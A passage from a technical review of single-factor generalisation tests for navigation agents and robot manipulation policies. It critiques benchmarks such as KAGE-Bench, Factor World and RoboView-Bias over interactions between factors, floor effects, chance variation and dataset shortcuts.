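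The house with the television is a clearer example. TD-MPC2 succeeded there in 98% of episodes with no change, and in at least 93% after any single change except new surfaces. The losses from changing the clutter, lighting, sky, other objects and goal separately add up to 8 points. Changing all five together reduced success to 57%, a loss of 41 points with a standard error of about 10. Testing each change alone would have suggested that all five were nearly harmless. Perhaps the agent could recognise its surroundings by several features and needed only some of them. RobustNav's agents also did particularly badly when several corruptions occurred together.

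The effect of a change also depends on when it comes in the sequence. New surfaces lowered PPO's success rate by 35 points when they were the only change but by 15 when they came last. In one of the smaller houses, the other changes had already reduced PPO's success rate to 23%, and new surfaces lowered it only to 22%. Two other agent types ended up at 18% and 19% in the same house. Some starting positions there may be so close to the bed that almost any agent comes within range of it, in which case success rates could hardly have fallen further.

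### What the house checks leave open

A goal swap can change the distance to the goal even in a copy that passes all three checks. The table sets those changes beside PPO's losses:

| House | Largest change in distance to the goal | Colour shift (grey levels) | PPO's loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.49 m | 1.0 | 61 |
| Bed, 460 positions | 0.25 m | 1.2 | 43 |
| Bed, 162 positions | 0.25 m | 1.0 | 41 |
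| Television | 0.00 m | 0.1 | about 0 |

(The last figure follows from PPO's average over the four houses.) PPO's score fell most where the distance changed most, and hardly at all where the distance stayed the same. TD-MPC2's unchanged 99% in the house with the fridge shows that the task was still easy for a good agent, but not that PPO was unaffected by the new shape. In training, every episode ended as soon as the agent came within range of the goal, so PPO never practised continuing for another step or two, which the new fridge might have required.

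However, the television swap also changed the image least, so an explanation based on appearance fits the table equally well. Repainting the original fridge without changing its shape would distinguish between the two explanations.

Surfaces raise a different problem, because an agent can use them as landmarks. An agent that always looks for the same bed in the same house could learn to turn left at the striped wall and go straight on at the grey one, without needing to recognise the bed. With new surfaces, it would get lost even if it could still recognise the bed. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the surface effect may mix lost position cues with other kinds of dependence on appearance. Hoftijzer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing in unfamiliar layouts, where knowing the old route didn't help. Comparing starts where the goal is visible with starts where it isn't would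 give some indication of how much of the effect comes from lost landmarks, because landmarks should matter less when the goal is in view.

The surface factor is also broad, since it covers walls, floors and ceilings at once, and each house has only one repaint. The effect of that repaint varied enormously:

| House | Colour shift from repaint (grey levels) | PPO's success | Average success of all agent types |
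|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, 128 positions | 23.6 | 91% → 86% | 94% → 83% |
| Bed, 162 positions | 70.7 | 94% → 79% | 94% → 62% |
| Fridge, 380 positions | 8.3 | 94% → 56% | 96% → 87% |
| Bed, 460 positions | 26.8 | 93% → 6% | 90% → 32% |
| Television, 681 positions | 8.5 | 97% → 67% | 94% → 63% |

The fourth house may have a floor plan that is hard to navigate without familiar surfaces, or its repaint may just have used an unlucky choice of materials. One repaint per house is not enough to tell which. The difficulty of a repaint also varied by agent. PPO lost more in the house with the fridge than in the 162-position house, but the average agent lost much less in the house with the fridge.

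For the cumulative sequence that ends with surfaces, the researchers ordered the changes from least to most harmful after seeing how each one alone affected the same agents. They chose this order to produce roughly the curve that resulted, which stays flat at first and then drops steeply. The sequence shows that surfaces still matter when everything else has changed, but it is much weaker as independent evidence that clutter is harmless.

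They also chose the statistical comparisons involving DINOv2 only after seeing how those agents had performed. This matters little for the largest differences, such as that between PPO and TD-MPC2+DINOv2, but the lead of TD-MPC2+DINOv2 over PPO+DINOv2 in houses where everything but clutter had changed is not statistically significant after correction for all 28 possible comparisons between agent types.

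### A platform game with 34 pairs of settings

In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues gave up realism to test many more changes. The agent runs to the right over uneven ground, using combinations of left, right and jump. It earns points for covering new ground and loses points for jumping, for standing still and at every step. An episode lasts 500 steps and succeeds if the agent covers a distance of 490. A perfect run covers about 500, so there is little room for delay.

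The game has 93 settings and can run at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, divided into six groups. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents for each pair, each for 25 million steps. Only the rendering differs within a pair, so by the theorem described earlier, the gap between training and test performance must come from how the agent responds to the new images.

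| Group | Pairs | Success, training settings | Success, test settings | Relative loss of success | Relative loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (such as brightness or hue) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 87% | 12% |
| Effects (added light sources) | 3 | 82% | 16% | 81% | 21% |
| Layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 63% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53% | 31% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
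| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21% | 2% |

The losses in this table are relative, so the background group's fall from 90% to 42% is listed as a loss of 53%, though it is a drop of 48 percentage points. The name "layout" is misleading because the only pair in that group changes the colour of the platforms from cyan to red and keeps their arrangement the same.

Success fell much more than distance in every group. With filters, the agents still covered 88% of their usual distance but hardly ever finished. This is partly because the threshold is strict. An agent that hesitates for a dozen steps covers 98% of the course and fails. A threshold of 400 would have made many of these losses look much smaller without any change in the agents' behaviour.

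### The training background matters too

The background group's average loss of 53% describes hardly any of its ten pairs:

| Training background | Test background | Success | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 90% → 1% | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple | 90% → 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 90% → 1% | 98.9% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 90% → 6% | 93.3% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80% → 65% | 18.8% |
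| One picture | Another picture | 94% → 85% | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 77% → 78% | −1.3% |

The other three pairs repeat some of these tests with the agent drawn as a skeleton instead of a simple shape, and give similar results. Across all ten pairs, the number of successes falls by 92% to 99% in the five that start from black and by at most 19% in the other five.

A group average therefore depends on which pairs the designers included. If they had used only black training backgrounds, the background group would have had the largest loss of the six groups, at about 96%. If they had left black out, it would have had the smallest, at about 7%. Each result describes a change from one particular value of a factor to another, so "agents are sensitive to backgrounds" is too general a conclusion.

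Black is a special case because an agent trained on it can treat anything that isn't black as part of the game. A purple background breaks this rule everywhere on the screen. A picture contains many colours and edges, so an agent trained on even one picture has to learn to tell the platforms from the scenery. This explanation is plausible, but the pairs do not test it directly. The picture-trained agents were never tested on the noise or the purple background that the black-trained agents failed on, so the two groups differ in their tests as well as their training.

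When the agent was drawn as a skeleton, adding other skeletons as distractors at fixed places in the level reduced successes by 1%. Skeletons that moved with the camera reduced them by 31%, and a mixture of 27 kinds of character moving with the camera reduced them by 14%. Seven moving shapes identical to the agent's own reduced them by 92%. Distractors seem to do the most harm when the agent could mistake them for itself, which may be why clutter made no difference in the houses, where the agent doesn't appear in its own view.

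Cherepanov and colleagues also show curves in which the set of test backgrounds grows from black alone to black and white, then black, white and red, and so on. Each episode uses one colour from the set. An agent that always succeeds on black and always fails on other colours would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. The curve would fall at each step even though the agent did equally badly on every added colour.

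### Choosing and scoring the pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot sweep in which they varied the rendering settings one at a time and looked at how well the standard agent performed. They kept pairs with gaps ranging from mild to severe. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but it means that the average loss in a group partly reflects how many severe cases they kept. They warn against reading the order of the groups as a universal ranking.

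Choosing pairs because they defeat one agent can also make other agents look better. The researchers trained a second kind of agent on images with random coloured patches and tested it on eight of the hardest pairs. It had a smaller relative loss than the standard agent on seven of them. On the eighth, which changed the platforms from cyan to red, its success rate in the test was only 4%, compared with 32% for the standard agent. Four other methods, at least some of which crop or shift the images, never learned the game. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that cropping and shifting destroyed the information about on-screen position that an agent needs to time its jumps.

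The description of the benchmark says that exactly one parameter changes in each pair, but some pairs change more than one visible attribute. Four of the five pairs for the agent's appearance start from a teal circle. One turns it into a skeleton, and the other three change its shape, its colour or both:

| Change from a teal circle | Success | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teal line (new shape) | 70% → 49% | 21 |
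| Pink circle (new colour) | 99% → 85% | 14 |
| Pink line (both) | 80% → 55% | 25 |

These results are weak evidence of an interaction. The separate losses add up to 35 points and the joint loss is 25, which gives an interaction of +10, but success in training differs by as much as 29 points between the rows (70% to 99%), even though all three have the same training settings. Each row comes from its own ten agents, and some agents never learned the game. Testing the same ten agents on all three changes would have removed this problem and required no extra training.

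A further difficulty is that the scores described earlier are each agent's best over training, taken from about five tests of 128 episodes each. Cherepanov and colleagues wanted to know whether a gap could be closed at any point in training, and the maximum is reasonable for that purpose. If even the best version of an agent succeeds in only 1% of episodes on a noisy background, an unlucky stopping point does not explain the failure.

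The maximum is less suitable for small gaps because luck can inflate it. An agent with a true success rate of 50% throughout would have an expected maximum of about 55% over five such tests. A 100% success rate in the training settings can't be inflated this way, so the gap between the two rates would look about 5 points smaller than it is. The highest success and the longest distance can also come from different points in an agent's training. This may be true of the results with randomly jittered colours, where average distance rose by 3% while success fell from 80% to 7%.

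Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared maximum scores with end-of-training scores on a set of Atari games. The choice between these protocols affected scores more than the choice of algorithm did, and one algorithm had seemed better than another mainly because its designers had reported maximum scores. KAGE-Bench's success rates are therefore not comparable with those of studies that test agents at the end of training.

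An agent can often succeed in this game without using the image. A fixed policy that always holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59% of episodes. Its generalisation gap is zero in every pair because it ignores the image. In 25 of the 34 pairs, it also succeeds more often than the trained agents do after the change.

A success rate of 55% after a change therefore doesn't prove that an agent can still see where it is going. Each jump reduces the reward by 10 points. The fixed policy scores about −5,000 per episode, while the agents that changed from a teal circle to a pink line averaged −351, so they cannot have been jumping all the time. For agents with success rates near 1%, the new images must have made them do worse than they would have by running and jumping blindly.

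### Realistic houses or a simple game

In the two studies, changes in lighting did little harm in the houses and a great deal in the game, but the changes were of very different sizes. New lighting shifted the colours in the houses by about 6 grey levels out of 255. The game's filters include a contrast setting of 128, where 1 leaves the image unchanged, and a hue shift of 180 degrees, the largest possible. Cherepanov and colleagues also tested one lighting effect at increasing strengths. Each house had only one change of lighting, so the house results do not show how strong a change those agents could tolerate.

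The houses allow tests that the game does not. A goal fridge can be replaced with a different model of fridge, a pretrained encoder has familiar objects to recognise, and the changes resemble those a household robot might meet. However, changing an object also alters the geometry, and there are few examples of each change. The game offers almost perfect control over what changes, many values of each factor and ten seeds per pair. Its agents took 8.5 billion training steps in total, compared with 60 million in the houses. But a circle on a black background has little in common with a furnished room, and there is no particular reason to expect the same factors to matter in both.

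Adding some of the game's breadth to the houses would take little compute, because new test scenes do not need new agents. Each house has 40 trained agents and 25 starts, so testing one more repaint of a house takes 1,000 episodes. Ten repaints for each of the five houses would take 50,000 episodes, or at most 10 million steps, a sixth of what the training took. That would show whether the 460-position house is unusually hard to navigate without its old surfaces or just happened to get a difficult repaint.

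## Robot test suites that vary one factor at a time

Several groups have also built single-factor test suites for robot arms, with manipulation tasks such as picking up a can or opening a door. Most of the policies in these suites learn by copying recorded demonstrations and receive no reward, so what they have practised depends on what the demonstrations contained.

### An early ranking of factors

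Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tried to find out which factors cause the most trouble. They built Factor World, a simulated suite of 19 tasks with 11 adjustable factors:

- lighting
- the texture, size, shape and starting position of the objects
- the textures of the table and of the background
- the positions of the camera and of the table
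- the starting pose of the robot arm
- distractors, which are objects that play no part in the task

The main experiment used three tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door) and seven of the factors. Xie and colleagues left out object size and shape because it is hard to write a scripted demonstrator that can handle any object. They left out the arm's starting pose because users can usually keep it fixed, and they randomised the object's position in every episode.

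"Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation" trained policies on demonstrations from 5 to 100 simulated environments, each with its own randomly drawn value for every factor. To test one factor, it gave that factor 100 new values, kept the rest of the set-up the same, and measured the generalisation gap, which is the drop in success rate from the training environments to the new ones. Despite the paper's title, these gaps are not shares of a total, because the losses from separate factors need not add up to the loss when all the factors change together.

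In simulation, new backgrounds, distractors and lighting were easier to handle than new table textures and camera positions. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table positions were about as hard as new table textures. The largest gap was 40 points with five training environments, but every gap was below 10 points with 100 environments.

Xie and colleagues also tested a physical robot on six picking tasks, using a policy trained on about 115,000 demonstrations. The number of attempts in each row follows from their description of the tests.

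| Change | Success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | not stated |
| Background | 88.9% | 36 |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 24 |
| Distractors | 80.6% | 36 |
| Table texture | 52.8% | 36 |
| Camera angle | 45.8% | 24 |

These results support dividing the factors into an easy group and a hard group, but there were too few attempts to rank all five. The difference between backgrounds and distractors is 8 points, with a standard error of about 8, and the difference between table texture and camera angle is 7 points, with a standard error of about 13.

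The comparison between backgrounds and table textures is the best controlled, because the researchers covered the wall and the table with the same patterned paper. Success fell by 3 points when the paper was on the wall and by 39 when it was on the table.

The ranking also depends on the demonstrations. Those for the physical robot varied the background, the easiest factor, but kept the camera angle, the hardest, fixed. Training a policy with many camera angles and one background might well produce a different ranking.

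### Two factors together

Xie and colleagues also tested all 21 pairs of the seven factors in simulation. They compared success after both changes, $P_{AB}$, with the lower of the success rates after each change alone, $P_A$ and $P_B$:

$$\frac{P_{AB} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

For 16 of the 21 pairs of factors, the result was between −6% and +6%. The paper concludes that most pairs do not compound, and that researchers can therefore study the factors one at a time.

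This measure can be zero even when the interaction is not. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes with no change, 80% with new lighting, 60% with a new table texture and 60% with both. The measure is zero, but the separate losses add up to 40 percentage points and the joint loss is only 30, so the interaction is +10 points. Adding the new lighting to the new texture doesn't lower the success rate further, perhaps because the lighting causes failures only in episodes that would fail with the new texture anyway.

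Compounding is also hard to detect when one of the changes does little harm. The physical robot succeeded 50.0% of the time with a new table texture and new distractors together, compared with the 41.7% expected if the separate losses added up. If there were 36 attempts, the standard error is about 8 points, so the result could mean either that the losses add up or that only the harder factor matters.

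Other suites give less reason to treat factors separately. *EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies with new backgrounds, new objects and reworded instructions, separately and all together. The combination was hardest for every policy. Factors also interacted in both directions in the matched houses described earlier.

### How much one factor contains

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) specifies its changes in unusual detail. It has 30 tasks for simulated robot hands, such as turning a tap or folding a pair of glasses. Each policy attempts each task 100 times, 20 with no change and 20 for each of four factors. Only one factor changes at a time.

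| Factor | Permitted changes |
|---|---|
| Camera | Overview camera: up to 7.5° sideways, 5° up or down, 10% in distance, 5 cm in each coordinate of the point it aims at and 5° in field of view; a second camera has similar or smaller limits |
| Lighting | Ambient light from 70% to 130% of normal, direct light from 75% to 125%, and a slight colour shift |
| Physical | Properties such as mass, friction and damping, with limits set for each task |
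| Spatial | Positions and angles of objects, and sometimes of the robot, over 1.5 times the range used in the demonstrations |

Every policy is tested with the same conditions, random seeds, room layouts and starting states, so no policy gets an easier set of episodes. But each factor has only five seeds, and each seed is used for four episodes. The 20 camera episodes for a task therefore contain about five different camera settings, which may not be typical of the whole range.

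Each factor combines several smaller ones. If a policy fails when the camera moves, the cause may be the angle, the distance or the field of view. The camera factor in Factor World combined a shift in position with a turn of a few degrees, and the background factor in EBench combines textures with lighting. Testing a combined factor can show whether a knocked camera would be a problem, but not which part of the change is responsible.

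Cheng and colleagues designed the suite mainly to measure how well practice on some tasks helps with related ones, and they report a single success rate over all 100 episodes. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of them. It is a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. This pooled rate can't be used to rank the four factors, but the individual episodes could be, because each policy has 600 attempts per factor across the 30 tasks.

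### Testing after varied training

EBench has 26 tasks for a two-armed robot, most of which require the robot to move around. It keeps training and test assets separate, so the textures, objects and wordings in the test are new to the policy. However, the training demonstrations already vary the background, the objects and the instructions.

Such a test measures something different from a comparison of matched scenes. Changing the wallpaper shows whether a policy trained with only one depends on it, whereas for a policy trained with hundreds, a new wallpaper shows whether the training variety was enough to cover it. A small loss in EBench therefore does not mean that the same policy would ignore the background after training in a single room. Factor World includes some cases in between, with training sets that range from 5 to 100 values of each factor.

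The four policies succeeded in 29% to 42% of episodes with new backgrounds or reworded instructions, 21% to 41% with new objects, and 19% to 38% with everything changed. The new objects differ in shape as well as appearance, so they may require a different grip.

Gao and colleagues also divide each policy's test success by its success in familiar scenes. π0.5 kept 91% of its success and an older model, π0, kept 83%, which are drops of about 4 and 7 percentage points. The familiar scenes provide only 130 episodes, so a difference this small could easily be due to luck.

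### Preferences among colours and viewpoints

*RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much success varies across many values of one factor, without treating any value as the normal one. The only task is grasping an object. The benchmark uses 141 object colours, 21 camera poses around the table, 9 slightly different camera orientations and 9 camera distances. It varies one of these at a time and keeps the others at a baseline value. It repeats each test with different object shapes, starting positions and wordings of the instruction.

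They also checked that the task remained solvable. GPT-4o screened every image for hidden or unclear objects, people then reviewed the images, and the researchers adjusted the scenes until more than 95% passed. This makes it unlikely that a failure occurred because the new camera pose hid the object.

The study's main score, the bias coefficient, is the standard deviation of the success rates across a factor's values, divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes the score very sensitive to overall ability. If one policy succeeds in 90% of attempts from half of the camera poses and 70% from the rest, while another succeeds in 20% and 0%, the standard deviation is 10 points for both, but the coefficient is 12.5% for the first and 100% for the second. One simple agent succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts across the camera poses and had a coefficient of 175%.

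Luck also raises the coefficient, because each combination of settings had only five attempts. If a policy's true chance of success is $p$ for every value, and the attempts are independent, luck alone produces a coefficient of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/5}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{5p}}$$

The table compares this with the coefficients reported for π0.

| Factor | Mean success | Reported coefficient | Coefficient from luck alone |
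|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 54% | 38% | 41% |
| Camera orientation | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Camera distance | 44% | 53% | 50% |
| Camera pose | 30% | 85% | 68% |

Only the coefficient for camera pose clearly exceeds what luck would produce. The others are weak evidence of any bias in π0, although Liu and colleagues describe all their agents as significantly biased. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the shapes, positions and wordings were all equally difficult. The evidence of colour bias is stronger for MOKA, in which a vision-language model chooses where to grasp and a separate controller moves the arm. Its colour coefficient was 139% with one vision-language model, and luck would account for about 82%.

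Averages over groups of colours are more reliable because they include many more attempts. All the agents did better with strong colours such as red than with grey or white. Liu and colleagues think this difference probably comes from the agents' pretrained vision models. For π0, there may be a simpler explanation. Its demonstrations varied only the object's shape and position and the wording, so if they used the baseline colour, which the paper gives as red, π0 was trained only on red objects. MOKA had no such training, so this would not explain the difference in its results.

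### Separating a hazard from an extra object

Adding an object to a scene can affect a robot because the object is dangerous or just because it is one more thing to see and avoid. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, built a test set that could separate these effects. They took household tasks from an existing safety benchmark and made two versions of each scene, keeping the goal the same. One version has a harmless extra object, such as a bowl, and the other has a hazardous one, such as a carving knife or a power strip.

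Suppose an agent completes a task safely in 70% of attempts in the original scene, 64% with a bowl added, and 50% with a power strip added instead (invented numbers). Adding any object lowers the success rate by 6 points, and the hazard lowers it by a further 14. Without the bowl test, we would attribute the whole 20-point drop to the hazard.

Lee and colleagues developed a method for training safer agents and used the set to compare agents, so they report one average over both kinds of scene and not this subtraction. Their untrained agent completed 90% of the tasks in this set and 66% in the ordinary test. That difference doesn't measure the effect of an extra object, because the ordinary test has only 32 tasks and this set has 147 variants.

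The pairs are not perfectly matched either. In tasks that use the stove, the researchers moved hazardous objects to the floor to keep them from interfering with cooking, so these objects may be in a different place from their harmless partners. The list of added objects has 198 entries, so some of the 147 scenes may lack a partner. The safety rules are also unchanged from the original task, so an agent that leaves the power strip somewhere dangerous loses no points unless an existing rule covers it. The hazardous version therefore mostly tests whether a dangerous-looking object disrupts the original task.

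### Why the ranking can reverse

Test suites disagree about whether changes to images or to instructions do more harm. *The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has 20 tasks and changes the images and objects but not the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 40 tasks and also rewrites the instructions, for example by adding distracting words or replacing an object's name with a description. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, cite it as evidence that rewording does less harm than visual changes. Their own suite gave the opposite result:

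| Policy | No change | New objects or surfaces | Visual changes | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 41% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| π0 | 50% | 49% | 53% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 65% | 69% | 58% |

Li and colleagues conclude that current policies are much more sensitive to the wording of an instruction than to changes in the camera image. But their visual changes are mostly mild. The blur has a standard deviation of half a pixel, the image shifts by at most five pixels, and the camera never moves to a new position. The rewording is more drastic. An instruction to put the apple on the plate may become a request to look at both fruits and place the red one there while the banana stays. A stronger blur or a simpler rewording could have made the policies appear more sensitive to the image than to the wording.

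This problem affects every ranking of factors, because their sizes have no common scale. Nobody can say whether turning a camera by 5° is a larger change than dimming the lights by 30%. The following results are invented and all belong to one policy:

| Camera turned by | Success | Lights dimmed by | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 2.5° | 86% | 30% | 80% |
| 5° | 70% | 60% | 60% |
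| 10° | 35% | 90% | 15% |

If a suite turned the camera by 5° and dimmed the lights by 30%, the losses might be 20 and 10 points, which would rank the camera as the harder factor. If another suite turned the camera by 2.5° and dimmed the lights by 60%, the losses might be 4 and 30 points, which would rank lighting as harder. Each ranking would be correct for the amounts of change used in that suite.

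The changes can also be smaller than the stated limits suggest. If a suite samples angles evenly between −7.5° and +7.5°, the average turn is 3.75° in either direction.

The amount the image changes isn't a common scale either, as the swapped goal objects in the matched houses showed. It is more useful to match the size of each change to the variation a robot will meet in use. If its camera mount can slip by 2° and the evening light is half as bright as at noon, testing those two changes shows which is the bigger problem for that robot, though the answer may be different in another building.

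Comparing two policies under the same change does not require a common scale. If both face the same 5° turn from the same starting positions, the one whose performance drops less is more tolerant of that turn.

### Testing several sizes of change

A dose-response curve shows how success changes as one factor moves further from its original value. In the invented table, success falls to 80% when the camera turns by about 3.5° or the lights dim by 30%. An engineer can compare these tolerances with the conditions in a particular building. They still don't show that one factor is harder than another in general, but the ranking no longer depends on a single size of change that the designers happened to choose.

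Factor World includes a partial version of such a curve. Xie and colleagues let the camera and table positions vary by up to 2.5, 5 and 7.5 cm, and the generalisation gap roughly doubled as the range widened. Their ranking of factors used the narrowest range, in which new table positions were about as hard as new table textures. With a wider range, table position would probably have ranked harder. However, the training range widened along with the test range, so each point describes a different policy, and a curve for one policy would require keeping its training fixed.

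Li and colleagues varied the number of obstacles on the work surface. When they raised it from zero to six, the share of episodes completed without a collision fell by 16 percentage points for π0.5 and by 21 for X-VLA. The share hardly changed between six obstacles and 15. They conclude that a few obstacles are enough to cause most of the unsafe behaviour.

But the tests included nothing between zero and six obstacles, so the fall could come anywhere from the first obstacle to the sixth. The flat part of the curve covers exactly the range in the demonstrations, which had either no obstacles or 6 to 15. Policies trained only on empty surfaces might keep getting worse as obstacles were added. Small differences along the flat part mean little, because each policy ran 160 episodes at each number of obstacles, which gives a standard error of up to 4 points.

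Success need not fall steadily as the change to a factor grows. In RoboView-Bias, every agent failed completely from some camera poses, but agents also did better from some changed poses than from the original one. A test that uses only two or three sizes of change could miss such a pattern. Textures and object models have no natural order, so a researcher can instead report how success varies across a large sample of them, with enough attempts on each to separate real differences from luck.

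### Scores with no room to fall

If a policy rarely succeeds before a factor changes, its success rate can't fall much afterwards. This floor effect is common in the harder suites. In two of the six task families in Evo-DexBench, almost every policy succeeded in less than 4% of episodes. In EBench, all four policies scored zero on two of the 26 tasks in every condition, so those tasks show no loss and make the average loss look smaller.

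Relative losses do not solve the problem. A fall in success rate from 4% to 1% is a 75% loss, but with 100 attempts in each condition, it means only three fewer successful episodes.

A ceiling effect can hide differences between policies that nearly always succeed. On LIBERO, the suite that LIBERO-Plus extends, the policies that Gao and colleagues compare all succeed in 94% to 98% of episodes. The pretrained π0 scored 94.1% on LIBERO and a version without robot pretraining scored 95.7%, while on EBench pretraining raised π0's score from 25% to 34%. The LIBERO scores come from different papers, and the version without pretraining used a different vision-language model. In a single-factor test, a policy near the ceiling may grip less accurately after the factor changes and still complete nearly every task.

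Scores that give credit for partial progress have more room to fall than success rates do. On the four main assembly tasks in Evo-DexBench, π0.5 succeeded in only 3% of episodes but earned 28 out of 100 points for progress. However, the designers decide how many points each stage is worth, so a fall from 28 points to 20 doesn't translate directly into a change in the number of completed tasks.

Li and colleagues tested most of their changes on 12 of their 80 tasks. They chose tasks with success rates near the middle so that scores had room to rise or fall, but the results may not hold for the easiest and hardest tasks.

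## Changing what varies in training while the test stays the same

A single-factor test shows what an agent depends on. To find out what in training caused that dependence, researchers train several agents on data that differ in one respect and give them all the same test. Suppose one group of agents trains in houses with red kitchens and another in houses with evenly mixed colours, and repainting the test houses lowers success from 80% to 40% for the first group and from 76% to 70% for the second (invented numbers). The drop is 40 points for the first group and 6 for the second, so training with red kitchens accounts for 34 points of the first group's loss.

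This comparison is less precise than testing one agent before and after a change, because the two groups contain different agents. Each group needs several training seeds, and any other difference between the training sets is a confound.

### Rooms, grids and the number of objects

In an early example, *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues studied when an agent can follow a new instruction made of familiar words. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to follow instructions such as "find a box" in a simulated room with two objects.

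In one experiment, the agent learned to find every object by name but practised negated instructions with only some of the objects. A negated instruction might ask it to find something that is not a box. The test used negated instructions for eight other objects. A random choice would be correct half of the time.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
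| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six objects, the agent did worse than chance because it often went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other training objects. The step from 6 to 40 objects better isolates the effect of the number of objects, because the 40 include the original six. The 100 are mostly different objects, many of them furniture, so the last row changes both the number and the kind of objects.

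The other comparisons changed the agent's surroundings or its view, with five agents in each condition:

| Task | Conditions compared | Test accuracy | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object by a new pairing of colour and shape | 2D grid, 3D room | 91%, 97% | Shapes, actions, view |
| Put an object on a bed | 2D grid, 3D room | 40%, 63% | Objects, actions, view |
| Put an object on a bed | Fixed view of the grid, view centred on the agent | 40%, 60% | How much of the grid is visible |
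| Choose an object by colour and shape | Classifier with one still image, moving agent | 80%, 100% | Number of images, learning method |

The 6-point difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the others are. In the bed task, the agent had practised lifting all ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed, and the test used the other seven. The grid agent saw everything from above and had four actions, while the agent in the room had a first-person view and 26 actions. Centring the grid view on the agent reduced the 23-point difference between them by 20 points, so the view probably explains most of it.

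The centred view was also smaller, 5 by 5 squares instead of 9 by 9, and hid part of the grid. Hill and colleagues therefore trained another set of agents with a centred view large enough to show the whole grid. These agents reached 64%, so the improvement came from the centring, not the hidden squares.

Only the negation experiment gave every agent the same test. In the others, each agent took the test in its own kind of environment, where objects may have been easier or harder to tell apart. For the bed task, training accuracy was 99% in both the grid and the 3D room, which suggests that objects were not much harder to tell apart in one than in the other.

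### Two halves of a dataset that never mix

Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, and each laboratory tends to have its own camera positions and tasks. A policy could therefore guess the task from the camera's viewpoint. Xing and colleagues reproduced this problem on a small scale with ten LIBERO tasks. In each task, a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl starts in a different place, which the instruction names.

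They split the demonstrations into two halves, each pairing a different set of bowl positions with a different range of viewpoints. The viewpoint therefore identified the half perfectly, just as wall colour identified the room in Hoftijzer and colleagues' houses. In the test, they swapped the pairings, showing each half's bowl positions from the other half's viewpoints. A policy that relies on the viewpoint should reach for a place where the bowl was paired with that viewpoint in training.

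Besides the success rate, they measured a "degree of shortcut learning". People watched a video of every attempt and scored it 1 if the robot clearly attempted the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

Xing and colleagues also derived a formula for how closely the two factors are linked in such a dataset. Let $u$ be the bowl's position and $v$ the viewpoint. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, so a choice between $n$ equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 n$. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. The normalised version is

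$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

It is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

The derivation assumes that the halves are the same size, that they share no positions or viewpoints, and that position and viewpoint are independent within each half. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the position within each half, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the viewpoint. The position reveals the half, so the uncertainty about position is 1 bit for the half plus the average uncertainty within the halves. The same is true of the viewpoint:

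$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1) + H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1) + H(v_2)}{2}$$

Knowing the viewpoint reveals the half, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing more about the position. The mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit. If $C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2)$ is the total entropy within the halves, then

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Two cases are easy to check by hand:

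- **C = 0.** Each half has one position and one viewpoint. Overall there are two of each, so $H(u) = H(v) = 1$ and the normalised value is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The formula gives 4/4 = 1.
- **C = 4 bits.** Each half has two equally likely positions and two equally likely viewpoints. Overall there are four of each, so $H(u) = H(v) = 2$. A viewpoint narrows the four positions to two, which is 1 bit, and the normalised value is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. The formula gives 4/8 = 1/2.

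### Where the formula can mislead

The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. Extra variety lowers the normalised value by adding other sources of uncertainty, but the viewpoint still predicts the half perfectly.

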